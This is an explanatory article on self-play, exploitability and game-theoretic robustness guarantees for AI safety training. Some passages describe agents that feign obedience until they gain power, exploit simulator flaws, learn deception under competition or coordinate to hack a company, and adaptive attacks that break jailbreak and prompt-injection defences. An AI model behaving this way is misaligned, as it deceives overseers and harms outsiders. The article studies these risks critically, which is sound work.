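# Self-play and population-based training as routes to robust AI systems

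## What is self-play, and what does it mean for an agent to be robust?

Self-play trains an artificial agent against itself, an earlier copy of itself, or another model learning at the same time. The idea goes back to a checkers program of the 1950s, and in the 2010s it produced programs of superhuman strength at chess and Go. Researchers have since applied it to robot control, cooperative games and language models. Part of its appeal is the hope that it will make agents safer, since an agent attacked throughout training should be hard to attack later. Whether that follows depends on what "hard to attack" means. Researchers use different definitions, and in practice an agent can meet one while falling far short of another.

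### Learning alone and learning against a learner

Most self-play is a kind of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards rather than worked examples. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the basic loop, in which the agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number that scores the action. The reward often comes late. A backgammon player, for example, learns whether it has won only at the end of the game, and must then divide the credit among dozens of moves. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy. Training changes the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, which is at most 1, usually makes later rewards count for less.

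In a fixed environment, a given policy's expected score stays the same over time. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that if one player in a two-player game is held fixed, the other faces an ordinary single-agent problem. When both players are learning, a reply that won yesterday may lose today because the opponent has changed, and a rising score may mean only that the opponent has got worse. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) counts this "non-stationarity" among the main difficulties of training several agents together, since it can keep them from converging.

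If the chance of winning depends on the difference in skill, as in the Elo ratings of chess, an agent far stronger than its fixed opponent wins nearly every game, so small improvements no longer show in its results. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain that self-play suits such games because the opponent improves along with the learner, so there is always something left to learn from.

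### From checkers to AlphaZero

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features. Attempts to have it learn while playing both sides had mostly failed, so Samuel split it into two players. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program usually made a drastic change to Alpha's scoring to get it out of a dead end. After 28 games the program was "a better-than-average player", though an erratic one. Bad play by the opponent often misled it, because a blunder could make Alpha's scoring look better than it was. Samuel therefore had the program learn less when a position turned out better than its score than when it turned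 out worse.

TD-Gammon, Tesauro's neural network for backgammon, started from random weights and chose the moves for both sides. After 200,000 games, a version with no built-in knowledge of good play matched Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. With hand-designed features added, version 2.1 finished one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion, over 40 games. Tesauro gave some of the credit to the dice, which force variety in play. He warned that in a game without chance, a self-playing system may explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a horrible strategy that works well enough against itself. Chess and shogi have no dice, so AlphaZero, the program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), used random noise in its choice of moves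 instead. AlphaZero knew only the rules at the start, and its latest network always played both sides. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had kept its best version so far in a role like that of Samuel's Beta, and replaced it only when a new version beat it by a set margin. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost no games to the chess engine Stockfish and eight to the shogi engine Elmo.

A match result is evidence of strength against the opponent in that match, and superhuman Go programs have lost to opponents trained specifically against them. Self-play also relies on the assumption, which Balduzzi and colleagues make explicit, that a policy that beats its predecessor will also beat all earlier policies. When this is false, training can cycle without overall improvement.

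One response is to keep a set of different opponents to train against, instead of a single one. Such methods are called population-based, but the term is used in two ways. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) uses it for a way of tuning training settings such as the learning rate. Many models train in parallel, each with its own settings. Every so often, a model that lags behind copies the weights and settings of a better one, varies the copied settings a little, and trains on. The models don't have to play against each other, and the paper applies the method to machine translation as well as video games. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "population-based training" for methods in which each new policy trains against a mixture of stored ones. Only this second use bears directly on robustness, because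 opponents are useful to train against when they differ, and tuning by copying may even make the models more alike.

### Exploitability, worked out by hand

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum if a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The table shows the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
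| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, a policy assigns a probability to each of the three moves. The best response to a policy is whatever scores highest against it, so the best response to a player who always plays rock is to always play paper. Scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors, so no single move is safe. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. At the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with probability one third, and each has an expected score of 0, which is the value of the game.

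Exploitability is the amount by which a best-responding opponent can push a policy below that value. Let a player choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. An opponent who answers with rock earns s − p per round on average; paper earns r − s, and scissors earns p − r. The exploitability of the policy is the largest of these three numbers. For a player who always chooses rock, r is 1 and the others are 0, so paper earns 1, the most that anyone can win in a round, and the exploitability is 1. A milder preference for rock, with probabilities of a half, a quarter and a quarter, gives away a quarter of a point per round. The uniform mix gives away nothing: all three answers earn 0, and so its exploitability is 0. It is also the only policy of which this is true, because the three numbers always add up to zero and the largest must therefore be positive unless they all vanish.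 (Timbers and colleagues average the shortfall over the two players. Other authors, as Bighashdel and colleagues note, use the sum, which doubles the figure when both players follow the same policy in a symmetric game like this one.)

The uniform mix is robust in a strong sense, since its owner can announce it in advance. An opponent who knows the probabilities, though not the next move, still cannot do better than break even. The same holds in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Write v(π₁, π₂) for the first player's expected payoff when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. Then

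max over π₁ of min over π₂ of v(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of v(π₁, π₂),

and both sides equal the value of the game. It costs a player nothing to commit first, provided that the policy it commits to is an equilibrium one. This is the theoretical basis of the hope that self-play might produce robust agents: if training reached an equilibrium, no opponent, familiar or new, could push the agent below the value of the game.

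The guarantee does not cover other kinds of games. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners serve seven years each if both confess and two years each if both lie. Each prisoner does better by confessing whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both confess, and each serves five years more than if both had lied.

Even in a zero-sum game, a policy that cannot lose in the long run may not win much. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing uniformly at random only ties, on average, with a player who always chooses rock. Timbers and colleagues found a similar result in Leduc poker, a very small poker game, when they played a near-equilibrium policy against a weak agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The near-equilibrium policy won, but only about 30% of what a best response could have won. The weak agent had trained for 100,000 episodes and was still slightly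 more exploitable than a player who moves at random.

### Estimating it in large games

Computing an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game tree. This is barely feasible for the simplest two-player form of Texas hold'em, which has some 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰. Researchers therefore freeze the policy under test and train a new agent, an exploiter, to beat it. The exploiter's winnings give a lower bound on the policy's true exploitability, but the bound can be loose. When Timbers and colleagues tried their exploiter on simple poker policies whose exploitability they could calculate, it found 69% of the available winnings against a policy that always calls. In chess, it learned to beat an early version of an AlphaZero-style agent but made no progress against later ones. The team attributed this to the exploiter never winning, which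 left it with nothing to learn from. Such a failure is weak evidence that the later versions were sound.

Such estimates can still track an agent's progress. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) pitted exploiters against Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and their average reward per round fell from about 1.0 against a barely trained Solly to about 0.25 against more advanced versions. The game had three players, one exploiter and two frozen copies of Solly, so the two-player guarantee does not apply. The absolute level of exploitability also matters, because a policy can be harder to exploit than another and still be easy to exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), almost all the policies selected from two-player training were harder to exploit than a policy trained alone, but exploiters still succeeded 90% to 96% of the time against three of the two-player methods.

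Exploitability also fails to distinguish between some agents that most people would consider very different. A strong chess agent that loses to one clever line of play and an agent that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues suggest that the effort an exploiter needs is also informative. The more an AlphaZero-style Go agent searched before each move, the longer their exploiter took to find a way to beat it.

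### Average cases, worst cases and adaptive attacks

Average-case strength is a policy's mean score over a stated mix of opponents or inputs. Worst-case robustness is its score against the most damaging opponent or input that the rules allow. The two measures can rank the same policies in opposite orders. Suppose a crowd of opponents plays scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each, with a win worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against this crowd, a player who always chooses rock averages a quarter of a point per round, while one who chooses uniformly at random averages zero. But an opponent who always plays paper beats the rock player every round, while the random player still averages zero.

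The same gap appears in image classifiers, where an attacker makes small changes to a picture to change its predicted label. A common defence is adversarial training, which means training on inputs chosen to make the model fail. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) planted a few hard test cases in the training data of an adversarially trained classifier by giving wrong labels to images near the boundary between two classes. They then measured how often a small change brought back the right label. Ordinary attacks succeeded on 36.82% of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly, while 91.10% of the planted images whose wrong labels it had learned flipped back. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable the easiest targets are. However, the two rates measure slightly different things, and Jung and Szyller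 created these weak spots themselves, so the difference does not estimate how often such cases occur naturally.

A defence can also do well against every attack its designers tried and still do badly against a new one. An adaptive attack is one built or trained against the specific defended system being tested. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker starts work after the defence is complete, knows how it works, and is bound only by the agreed limits on what an attacker may do. In game-theoretic terms, the attacker is looking for a best response. Attacks tuned to older defences are a poor substitute, because they may fail against a new defence merely because they don't fit it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore treats resistance to non-adaptive attacks as necessary but not sufficient.

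*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how much this matters for language models by re-examining 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its rules forbid. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in content the model reads and meant to override its legitimate instructions. Most of the original evaluations had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and raised the success rate above 90% for most of the 12. They deliberately allowed the attacker a large amount of computing because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much computing it would take.

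## Why might an agent trained against others be safer than one trained alone?

A developer might train a language model to refuse harmful requests by raising its average score on a fixed collection of attacks. That score doesn't measure how the model responds to prompts outside the collection, so good behaviour on those prompts depends on how well the model generalises. An opponent that searches for weak points can find some that the collection misses, so training can address those too. The case for training agents against each other rests on a theorem about what happens if the opponent finds every weak point, and on a looser argument about how agents learn. The main objection is that competition may also teach agents to deceive, or to pursue aims that nobody gave them.

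### The guarantee

In a two-player zero-sum game, the guarantee follows almost directly from the definition of an equilibrium. Let π₁* and π₂* be equilibrium policies, with v(π₁, π₂) again the first player's expected payoff. The second player cannot gain by changing policy alone. Because the second player's gains are the first player's losses, this means that

v(π₁*, π₂) ≥ v(π₁*, π₂*) for every policy π₂.

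A player who uses π₁* therefore gets at least the value of the game against any opponent. This includes opponents with other aims, since they cannot push the score lower than an opponent who is trying to minimize it.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model both writes attacks and responds to them. In the paper's idealised game, an attacker sends a prompt, a defender responds, and a judge (another model) scores the exchange. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe response and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, depending on its quality. A refusal scores 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. The attacker's score is the defender's with the sign reversed.

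Write V(A, D) for the defender's expected score when the attacker uses policy A and the defender uses policy D, and let A* and D* be equilibrium policies. The theorem is that D* responds safely to every prompt. The proof takes four steps:

1. A defender that refuses everything scores 0 against any attacker.
2. At equilibrium, the defender cannot gain by switching to that policy, so V(A*, D*) ≥ 0.
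3. The attacker cannot gain by switching either, even to a policy that sends one particular prompt x every time. The defender's expected score on x is therefore at least V(A*, D*), and so at least 0.
4. An unsafe response to x would score −1. The response must therefore be safe, and x could have been any prompt.

The fourth step works if the defender has one fixed response to each prompt. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and then the third step limits only the average score. Suppose the attacker always sends a prompt to which no response scores better than a refusal, and the defender refuses it. Suppose the defender would respond to a second prompt with an excellent safe answer half the time, scoring 1, and an unsafe answer the other half, scoring −1. The average is 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to the second prompt. The defender gains nothing by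 improving its answers to that prompt, because the attacker never sends it. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender is unsafe half the time on the second prompt. Excluding such cases requires a stronger condition, subgame perfection, under which the defender must respond as well as it can to every prompt, including those the attacker doesn't use.

Refusing everything is also an equilibrium policy in this example, so the theorem alone does not guarantee that the resulting model will be useful. In practice, Liu and colleagues include harmless prompts and penalise the defender for refusing them.

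### The conditions behind it

The theorem describes an equilibrium, but as Liu and colleagues point out, it does not guarantee that training will reach one. Coming close may not be enough. Suppose training stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing policy. The steps of the proof then show that the defender's average score on any prompt is at least −2ε. If ε is 0.01 and the best safe response to some prompt is a refusal, the defender could still respond unsafely 2% of the time. Someone who sent that prompt 100 times would have about an 87% chance of getting at least one unsafe response. Self-play can also cycle through strategies without coming close to equilibrium. After Self-RedTeam training, an automated attack that repeatedly reworded a single prompt still succeeded 11% to 19% of the time, depending on the model.

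The proof also assumes the attacker can switch to any prompt. The attacker in Self-RedTeam is a language model that rewrites existing requests in at most 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a penalty discourages it from drifting far from the way it wrote before training. It may have almost no chance of producing an odd string of characters that would break the defender. If it never tries that string, the defender gets no training on it, and the two models can appear to have reached equilibrium when the attacker has only run out of attacks it can find. The theorem also covers only games in which the attacker sends one prompt, whereas a real user can spread a request over a long conversation.

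A third condition is that the judge is right. If the judge labels some kind of harmful response as safe, training doesn't penalize the defender for giving it or reward the attacker for eliciting it, so more self-play won't expose the mistake. Liu and colleagues trained one model with a different judge and tested others with judges not used in training, and the models still improved on most measures. The gains therefore probably didn't come from exploiting one judge's errors, though different judges may make the same errors.

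The scores that Liu and colleagues used in training also differ from those in the proof. They add one amount for avoiding harm and another for refusing when, and only when, the prompt is harmful. If the two amounts are equal, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt scores 0, just like a needless refusal, so a score of 0 no longer implies a safe response. Further terms reward correct formatting and, for the attacker, keeping the intent of the original request. Liu and colleagues treat these as limits on which policies the players may use, and write that the theorem then applies "verbatim". But one proposed limit forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests. This rules out refusing everything, the policy that the first two steps of the proof rely on. A policy that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones safely could replace it, but the proof would then need the assumption that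 such a policy exists and that the judge always scores it at 0 or more.

Finally, the proof holds only for two players with opposed interests, but a model that reads a web page for a user deals with both the user and whoever wrote the page. With three or more players, an equilibrium guarantees only that no player gains by changing policy alone, so two attackers may still do better by changing their policies together. The defender can restore the guarantee by treating everyone else as a single opponent, but then it must assume the worst about the user it is supposed to help.

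The third step relies on opposed interests to infer that the defender won't lose if the attacker can't gain. If a developer also rewards the attacker for novelty, to keep its attacks varied, an old attack may still work at equilibrium, but the attacker has no incentive to use it because a new one earns more.

### An opponent as a curriculum

Even if training never reaches an equilibrium, an agent may learn more from an opponent that also learns than from a fixed set of examples. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, explain why with a solitary version of Go. The player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. Once a learner finds the best solution, which is to line the edge of the board, it has nothing more to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one,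 the white stones get in the way and the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

When one player changes strategy, the other's best response changes too, so its old habits stop working and it has to explore, even if it is only trying to maximize its score. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum, because the learners generate it themselves. This saves researchers from designing an endless supply of new tasks, a bottleneck that Leibo and colleagues call the "problem problem".

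The alternative to self-play for a model that must withstand attacks is usually training on a fixed dataset. Liu and colleagues found that a defender trained on fixed attacks soon gave almost no harmful responses to them. But on a separate set of disguised harmful requests, it gave harmful responses 51% of the time, compared with 37% for the defender trained by self-play. They attribute the difference to overfitting, meaning the first defender had learned its training attacks too narrowly.

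Natasha Jaques, a senior author of the Self-RedTeam paper, argues in the abstract of a 2026 talk, *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, that current safety training treats the user as a static environment, when users are "dynamic, non-stationary, best-responding agents". On this view, jailbreaks and the manipulation of users by chatbots both result from leaving the user's reactions out of training. Her earlier talk, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (2025), describes the usual practice, in which one team attacks a finished model and another trains the model on a dataset of the successful attacks. This is convenient for the organisation, but an attacker facing a model that doesn't change has little reason to look beyond the attack that works best, so it keeps finding the same few. If the defender learns at the same time, each successful attack soon stops working and the attacker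 has to find another. Jaques expects this process eventually to cover the whole space of attacks.

That expectation is stronger than the argument supports. An attacker only has to find something that works now, so if the defender forgets how to handle an old attack, the attacker can use it again. Leibo and colleagues themselves warn that an autocurriculum can cycle through the same challenges, as in rock-paper-scissors. The description of users as best-responding also fits some of them much better than others. Most people who use a chatbot are not trying to break it, although the few who are can try many times and share what works.

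Another reason to doubt that self-play prepares a model for users who adapt is that developers normally stop training the model before release, after which attackers can keep learning but the model cannot. This would do no harm if the model had reached an equilibrium, because an equilibrium policy is safe even if attackers know it in advance. Otherwise, the released model is a fixed target. It may have seen a wider range of attacks than a model trained on a dataset, but it still has to face new ones designed specifically for it.

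### What competition might teach instead

Ngo, an AI safety researcher, starts from the same idea of an automatic curriculum but is more worried about the results. In the 2020 post *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with cognitive skills as broad as a person's. Ngo predicts that if AGI comes from training many agents together in rich simulated worlds, the reward will not directly encourage its most intelligent behaviour. Agents rewarded for gathering virtual food might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions, because these help them compete for food. Penalising undesirable behaviour would be difficult, since it isn't clear what counts as undesirable in a simulation whose tasks have no value in themselves.

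Ngo's main concern is that motives acquired in this way could survive later training. Suppose an agent has learned to want resources because they were useful in nearly every situation it met. Developers then give it a little extra training to run a company, where they don't want it to hoard anything. The agent could drop the old motive, or it could conclude that the best way to amass resources in the long run is to feign obedience until it has more power. Either way, it would look like a good chief executive. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it takes only one more inference, while the first requires removing a goal reinforced by a very long period of training.

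In related posts from 2020 and 2021, Ngo suggests that competition with other people may have driven the evolution of deception, manipulation and the desire for power in humans, and that competition could produce the same traits in AI. Ngo tentatively ranks four kinds of training from safest to most dangerous: answering questions, acting in a range of limited tasks such as games, acting in large simulations over long periods, and competing with other agents. The safest kind would also be the hardest way to reach AGI. Ngo therefore proposes starting with competition and moving an agent to safer kinds of training as it becomes more capable, hoping it does not keep dangerous traits from the earlier stages. These conjectures are not based on experiments, and the introduction to the series, *Shaping safer goals*, calls its proposals "speculative brainstorming".

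Some readers doubted that narrow training is much safer. One commented that a system able to write a good advertising slogan needs some model of human psychology and business, and must be able to work towards a long-term goal such as profit. Another accepted the ranking but thought the differences were trivial compared with the overall risk. Ngo replied that he still found it quite plausible that an AI could be much more intelligent than people but much less inclined to pursue its own goals.

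Others pointed out that honesty also evolved among people who lived and competed together, so group training might select for it as well under some conditions. Selection favors honesty when a group can make lying hurt the liar, or when those who benefit from an honest act are likely to share the trait behind it, as relatives share genes. A developer could try to build such conditions into a simulation. But one participant objected that agents might then learn to be honest with each other without becoming honest with people.

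Effective cooperation between AI systems can endanger outsiders. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) describes how a group of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. The incident shows that cooperation among agents is not enough to make them safe, but it concerns agents at work and is not evidence that group training caused the problem.

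Ngo's remedy is to teach obedience during the long period of group training. People would give the agents instructions in the simulation and reward them heavily for obeying. Many of the instructions would conflict with the agents' existing motives. One commenter replied that the agents might learn to obey only because it helped them survive and gain resources, which is the same problem as with the chief executive. Ngo agreed this was a concern but hoped that starting early would help, perhaps 20% of the way through training rather than 99%. Another commenter noted that in a competitive world an agent could profit by imitating the human voice and ordering the others to bring it food, so the others would learn to distrust instructions.

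### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), published the year before Ngo's post, reports an experiment relevant to both the hopes and the fears. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers shared a space with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. At each moment the hiders scored 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the reverse. For the first 40% of each game the seekers could not move and nobody scored. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but earned no points for doing so.

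After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to use ramps to get in. After only 10 million more, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building. The researchers expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million games in all, the seekers were climbing a locked ramp to reach the top of a box and then riding the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents move themselves without touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box could move it by holding it. The hiders responded by locking the boxes as well.

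Box surfing, as the researchers called it, was one of several tricks that relied on flaws in the simulated world. The technology news site Packt Hub lists others. Some hiders used a quirk in how objects collide to remove the ramps from the play area, and seekers found they could launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally took a box and kept running. OpenAI wrote in its own account that agents often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics.

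In a variant of the game, the hiders found a surprising strategy that didn't exploit a flaw in the physics. Baker and colleagues scattered 50 pieces of food around the middle of a room, rewarded the hiders for keeping it from the seekers, and expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers still couldn't move, and walled them in with boxes.

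These results support Ngo's prediction in a limited form. A simple reward and a learning opponent led to behaviour the designers had neither directly rewarded nor foreseen. The experiment did not test for deception or motives that survive a change of task, and it gives no reason to think the agents showed either. It also does not show that competition makes such exploits more common. Agents trained alone exploit flaws in their environments too, and Baker and colleagues did not compare the two rates.

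Competition also corrected one of the exploits. The hiders lost games to box surfing, so they learned to prevent it. The seekers had no comparable way to counter hiders who ran out of the play area, so the researchers had to add a penalty. An opponent in training can discourage behaviour that makes it lose, if it has some way to respond, but it has no incentive to correct behaviour that troubles only the designers.

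The experiment is also mixed evidence for the automatic curriculum. The agents went through six stages, two more than the researchers had expected, but Baker and colleagues doubted that this environment would produce any more. When they removed the walls and reduced other random variation, the agents sometimes got through only two stages. On five new tasks with the same objects, agents with hide-and-seek experience did slightly better than both comparison groups on three. On the other two, one of the comparison groups did slightly better or learned faster. One of these two tasks was keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight. Agents from the first stage of training did very well on it and agents from later stages did worse, so continued competition evidently did not preserve every skill they had learned. Baker and colleagues also did not freeze the final hiders and train new seekers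 against them, so the experiment does not show how robust the final strategies were.

### Deception under competition

Later work with language models measures traits closer to those that worry Ngo. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, a simulated audience of 20 chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. They then used another model to check for misrepresentation, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. The rate of bad behaviour rose in nine of ten comparisons, which covered five measures for each model.

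Most of the absolute changes were small. One model's rate of misrepresentation in sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4% with the simpler of two training methods, while its sales hardly improved. Its rate of disinformation on social media rose more with the other method, from 1.7% to 4.8%, but the second model's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The audience did not learn, and the competing messages came from the same model, so the setup was closer to training a model alone on a persuasive task than to self-play. The results are evidence against the idea that narrow training is safe, but they do little to separate the effect of having an opponent from the effect of rewarding persuasion.

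In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had two language models bid against each other for a contract. Each had private information about its real abilities, and a third model chose between them knowing only what they told it. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. When the instructions permitted deception, one model's share of wins rose from 12% to 56% after rewriting, and it made false claims more often. Ying and colleagues conclude that such competition pushes agents towards deception even when nobody steers them towards it.

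The study changed only the models' written instructions, not their weights, and allowed one round of rewriting, so it cannot show what long training would do. The models were also deceptive from the start, making at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions of single-proposal bidding with no mention of deception. Competition therefore did not create the deception, though it may have made it more effective. It also matters that the customer could not check any claim, since lying is most profitable when nobody can detect it.

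Safety training by self-play gives the attacker an incentive to mislead. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker earns reward for disguising a harmful request so that the defender will answer it. Both roles share the same weights, so the model that developers want to make safer also practises deception. Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on refusals, harmless requests and general ability. Those tests would show if the defender had become easier to attack, but not necessarily if it had become more willing to deceive people in other settings.

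## Why does self-play go round in circles?

In its simplest form, self-play trains each version of an agent only to beat the last, so it does not aim directly for an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts with rock learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it in every round, so a developer who checked only the latest win rate would think the agent was steadily improving. Meanwhile, its exploitability stays at 1, and every third update returns it to its starting move.

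In practice, most agents change their policies gradually instead of jumping to a best response. Gradual learners can cycle too, and some move further from the equilibrium as training continues.

### Small steps in a simple game

A simple example is a game in which one player chooses a number x, the other chooses a number y, and the score is f(x, y) = xy. The first player wants a low score and the second wants a high one. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, because when one number is 0, changing the other does not change the score.

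This game is closely related to matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. If the players show heads with probabilities ½ + x and ½ + y, the expected score of the player who wants a match is 4xy.

Gradient-based training moves each player in the direction that improves its own score fastest. The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both players take a step of size h at the same time,

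new x = x − hy

new y = y + hx.

The squared distance from the equilibrium is x² + y². After the step it is

(x − hy)² + (y + hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²),

because the terms −2hxy and +2hxy cancel. The distance therefore grows at every step, whatever the step size. If h is 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, and after 100 steps the players are 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64 times as far from the equilibrium as when they started. They also circle it about once every 63 steps, so their path is an outward spiral.

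Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players go round in a circle forever. If they take turns, so that the second player responds to the first player's new number instead of the old one, x² − hxy + y² never changes, which keeps them on a fixed ellipse for step sizes h below 2. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that simultaneous steps diverge in this game, while alternating steps stay within bounds without converging. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are a related case of competing learners, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones.

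### Looking one step ahead

The players spiral outwards because each responds to where the other is, not to where it is going. In the extragradient method, each player takes a trial step, works out the slopes at the trial point, then returns to its starting point and takes the real step using those slopes. The trial point is (x − hy, y + hx), so

new x = x − h(y + hx) = (1 − h²)x − hy

new y = y + h(x − hy) = (1 − h²)y + hx.

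The cross terms cancel again, and the squared distance from the equilibrium changes by the factor

(1 − h²)² + h² = 1 − h² + h⁴.

This is below 1 for any step size between 0 and 1. If h is 0.1, the distance falls to about 61% of its original value in 100 steps, whereas simultaneous steps increase it to 164%.

Optimistic methods have a similar effect without the trial step, because they use the previous slope to predict the next one. Multiplicative weights, for example, is a standard learning rule that multiplies each move's probability by a factor based on how well the move scores. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) proves that an optimistic form of this rule converges.

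A self-play agent must estimate its slopes from a sample of games, and the resulting noise can undo the benefit of the extragradient method. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019) gives an example where the method converges with exact slopes but diverges with noisy ones. *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (2020) proposes making the trial step longer than the real one, and proves that this restores convergence for a class of problems that includes xy. Games between neural networks generally fall outside that class, because the score depends on the networks' weights in a much more complicated way.

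### When only the average settles

Another approach is to let the players cycle and use their average policy. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each player chooses the best response to the opponent's whole history instead of its latest move. Suppose two players do this in rock-paper-scissors, both starting with rock and switching moves whenever two tie for best. They play rock once and paper twice, then cycle forever through three scissors, three rocks and three papers. After 15 rounds, each has played four rocks, five papers and six scissors. The best response to that mix earns only 1/15 of a point per round, and after n rounds it earns 1/n. The average therefore approaches the equilibrium, even though the latest move remains as exploitable as ever.

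The general argument uses regret, which is how much more a player would have scored, per round, by sticking to the best single move in hindsight. Suppose both players have a regret of at most ε, and the first player's average score is u. Then:

1. No response to the second player's average policy can earn more than u + ε, since otherwise the first player would have more regret.
2. No response to the first player's average policy can push the first player below u − ε, since otherwise the second player would have more regret.
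3. The value of the game lies between these two limits, which are 2ε apart, so neither average policy has an exploitability above 2ε.

Many learning rules drive regret to zero, so their average policies approach equilibrium, but their latest policies can keep cycling. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a family of rules called "follow the regularized leader", in which each player favours the moves that would have scored best so far, with a penalty that discourages committing to just one. When learning is continuous, regret falls at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the elapsed time, whatever the opponents do. But if the game has an equilibrium that uses every move, as rock-paper-scissors does, the players' policies almost always return arbitrarily close to where they started, infinitely often. The proof uses a quantity that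 stays constant during learning, as x² + y² does in the game xy when the steps are infinitely small.

The players gradually give up any moves that no equilibrium uses and keep cycling among the rest. They are sure to settle only when the game has a single equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

Learning in discrete steps makes the cycling worse, as in xy. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) showed in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that players who use multiplicative weights move away from an equilibrium that uses every move. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proves that in games with two moves per player, gradient learners' regret vanishes even with a fixed step size, although their policies also move away from the equilibrium. The argument for averaging depends on low regret, and averaging can fail without it. When players in xy take simultaneous steps,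 their numbers grow without limit, and their averages diverge too.

Policies are easy to average when they are short lists of probabilities, but this is awkward with neural networks. An agent could store every network from training and pick one at random before each game, but this takes a lot of memory. It could instead train another network to imitate the average, which introduces errors. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) gave these as reasons to look for a method whose latest policy converges.

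Averaging the networks' weights takes less computation, but it doesn't average their behaviour. Averaging the weights of a network that plays rock and one that plays paper might produce a network that plays scissors. Even so, weight averaging often helps. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) used plain self-play to train an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information, and found that the agent consistently played better with a running average of its weights than with the latest ones. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Plain self-play can therefore produce superhuman agents despite the risk of cycling.

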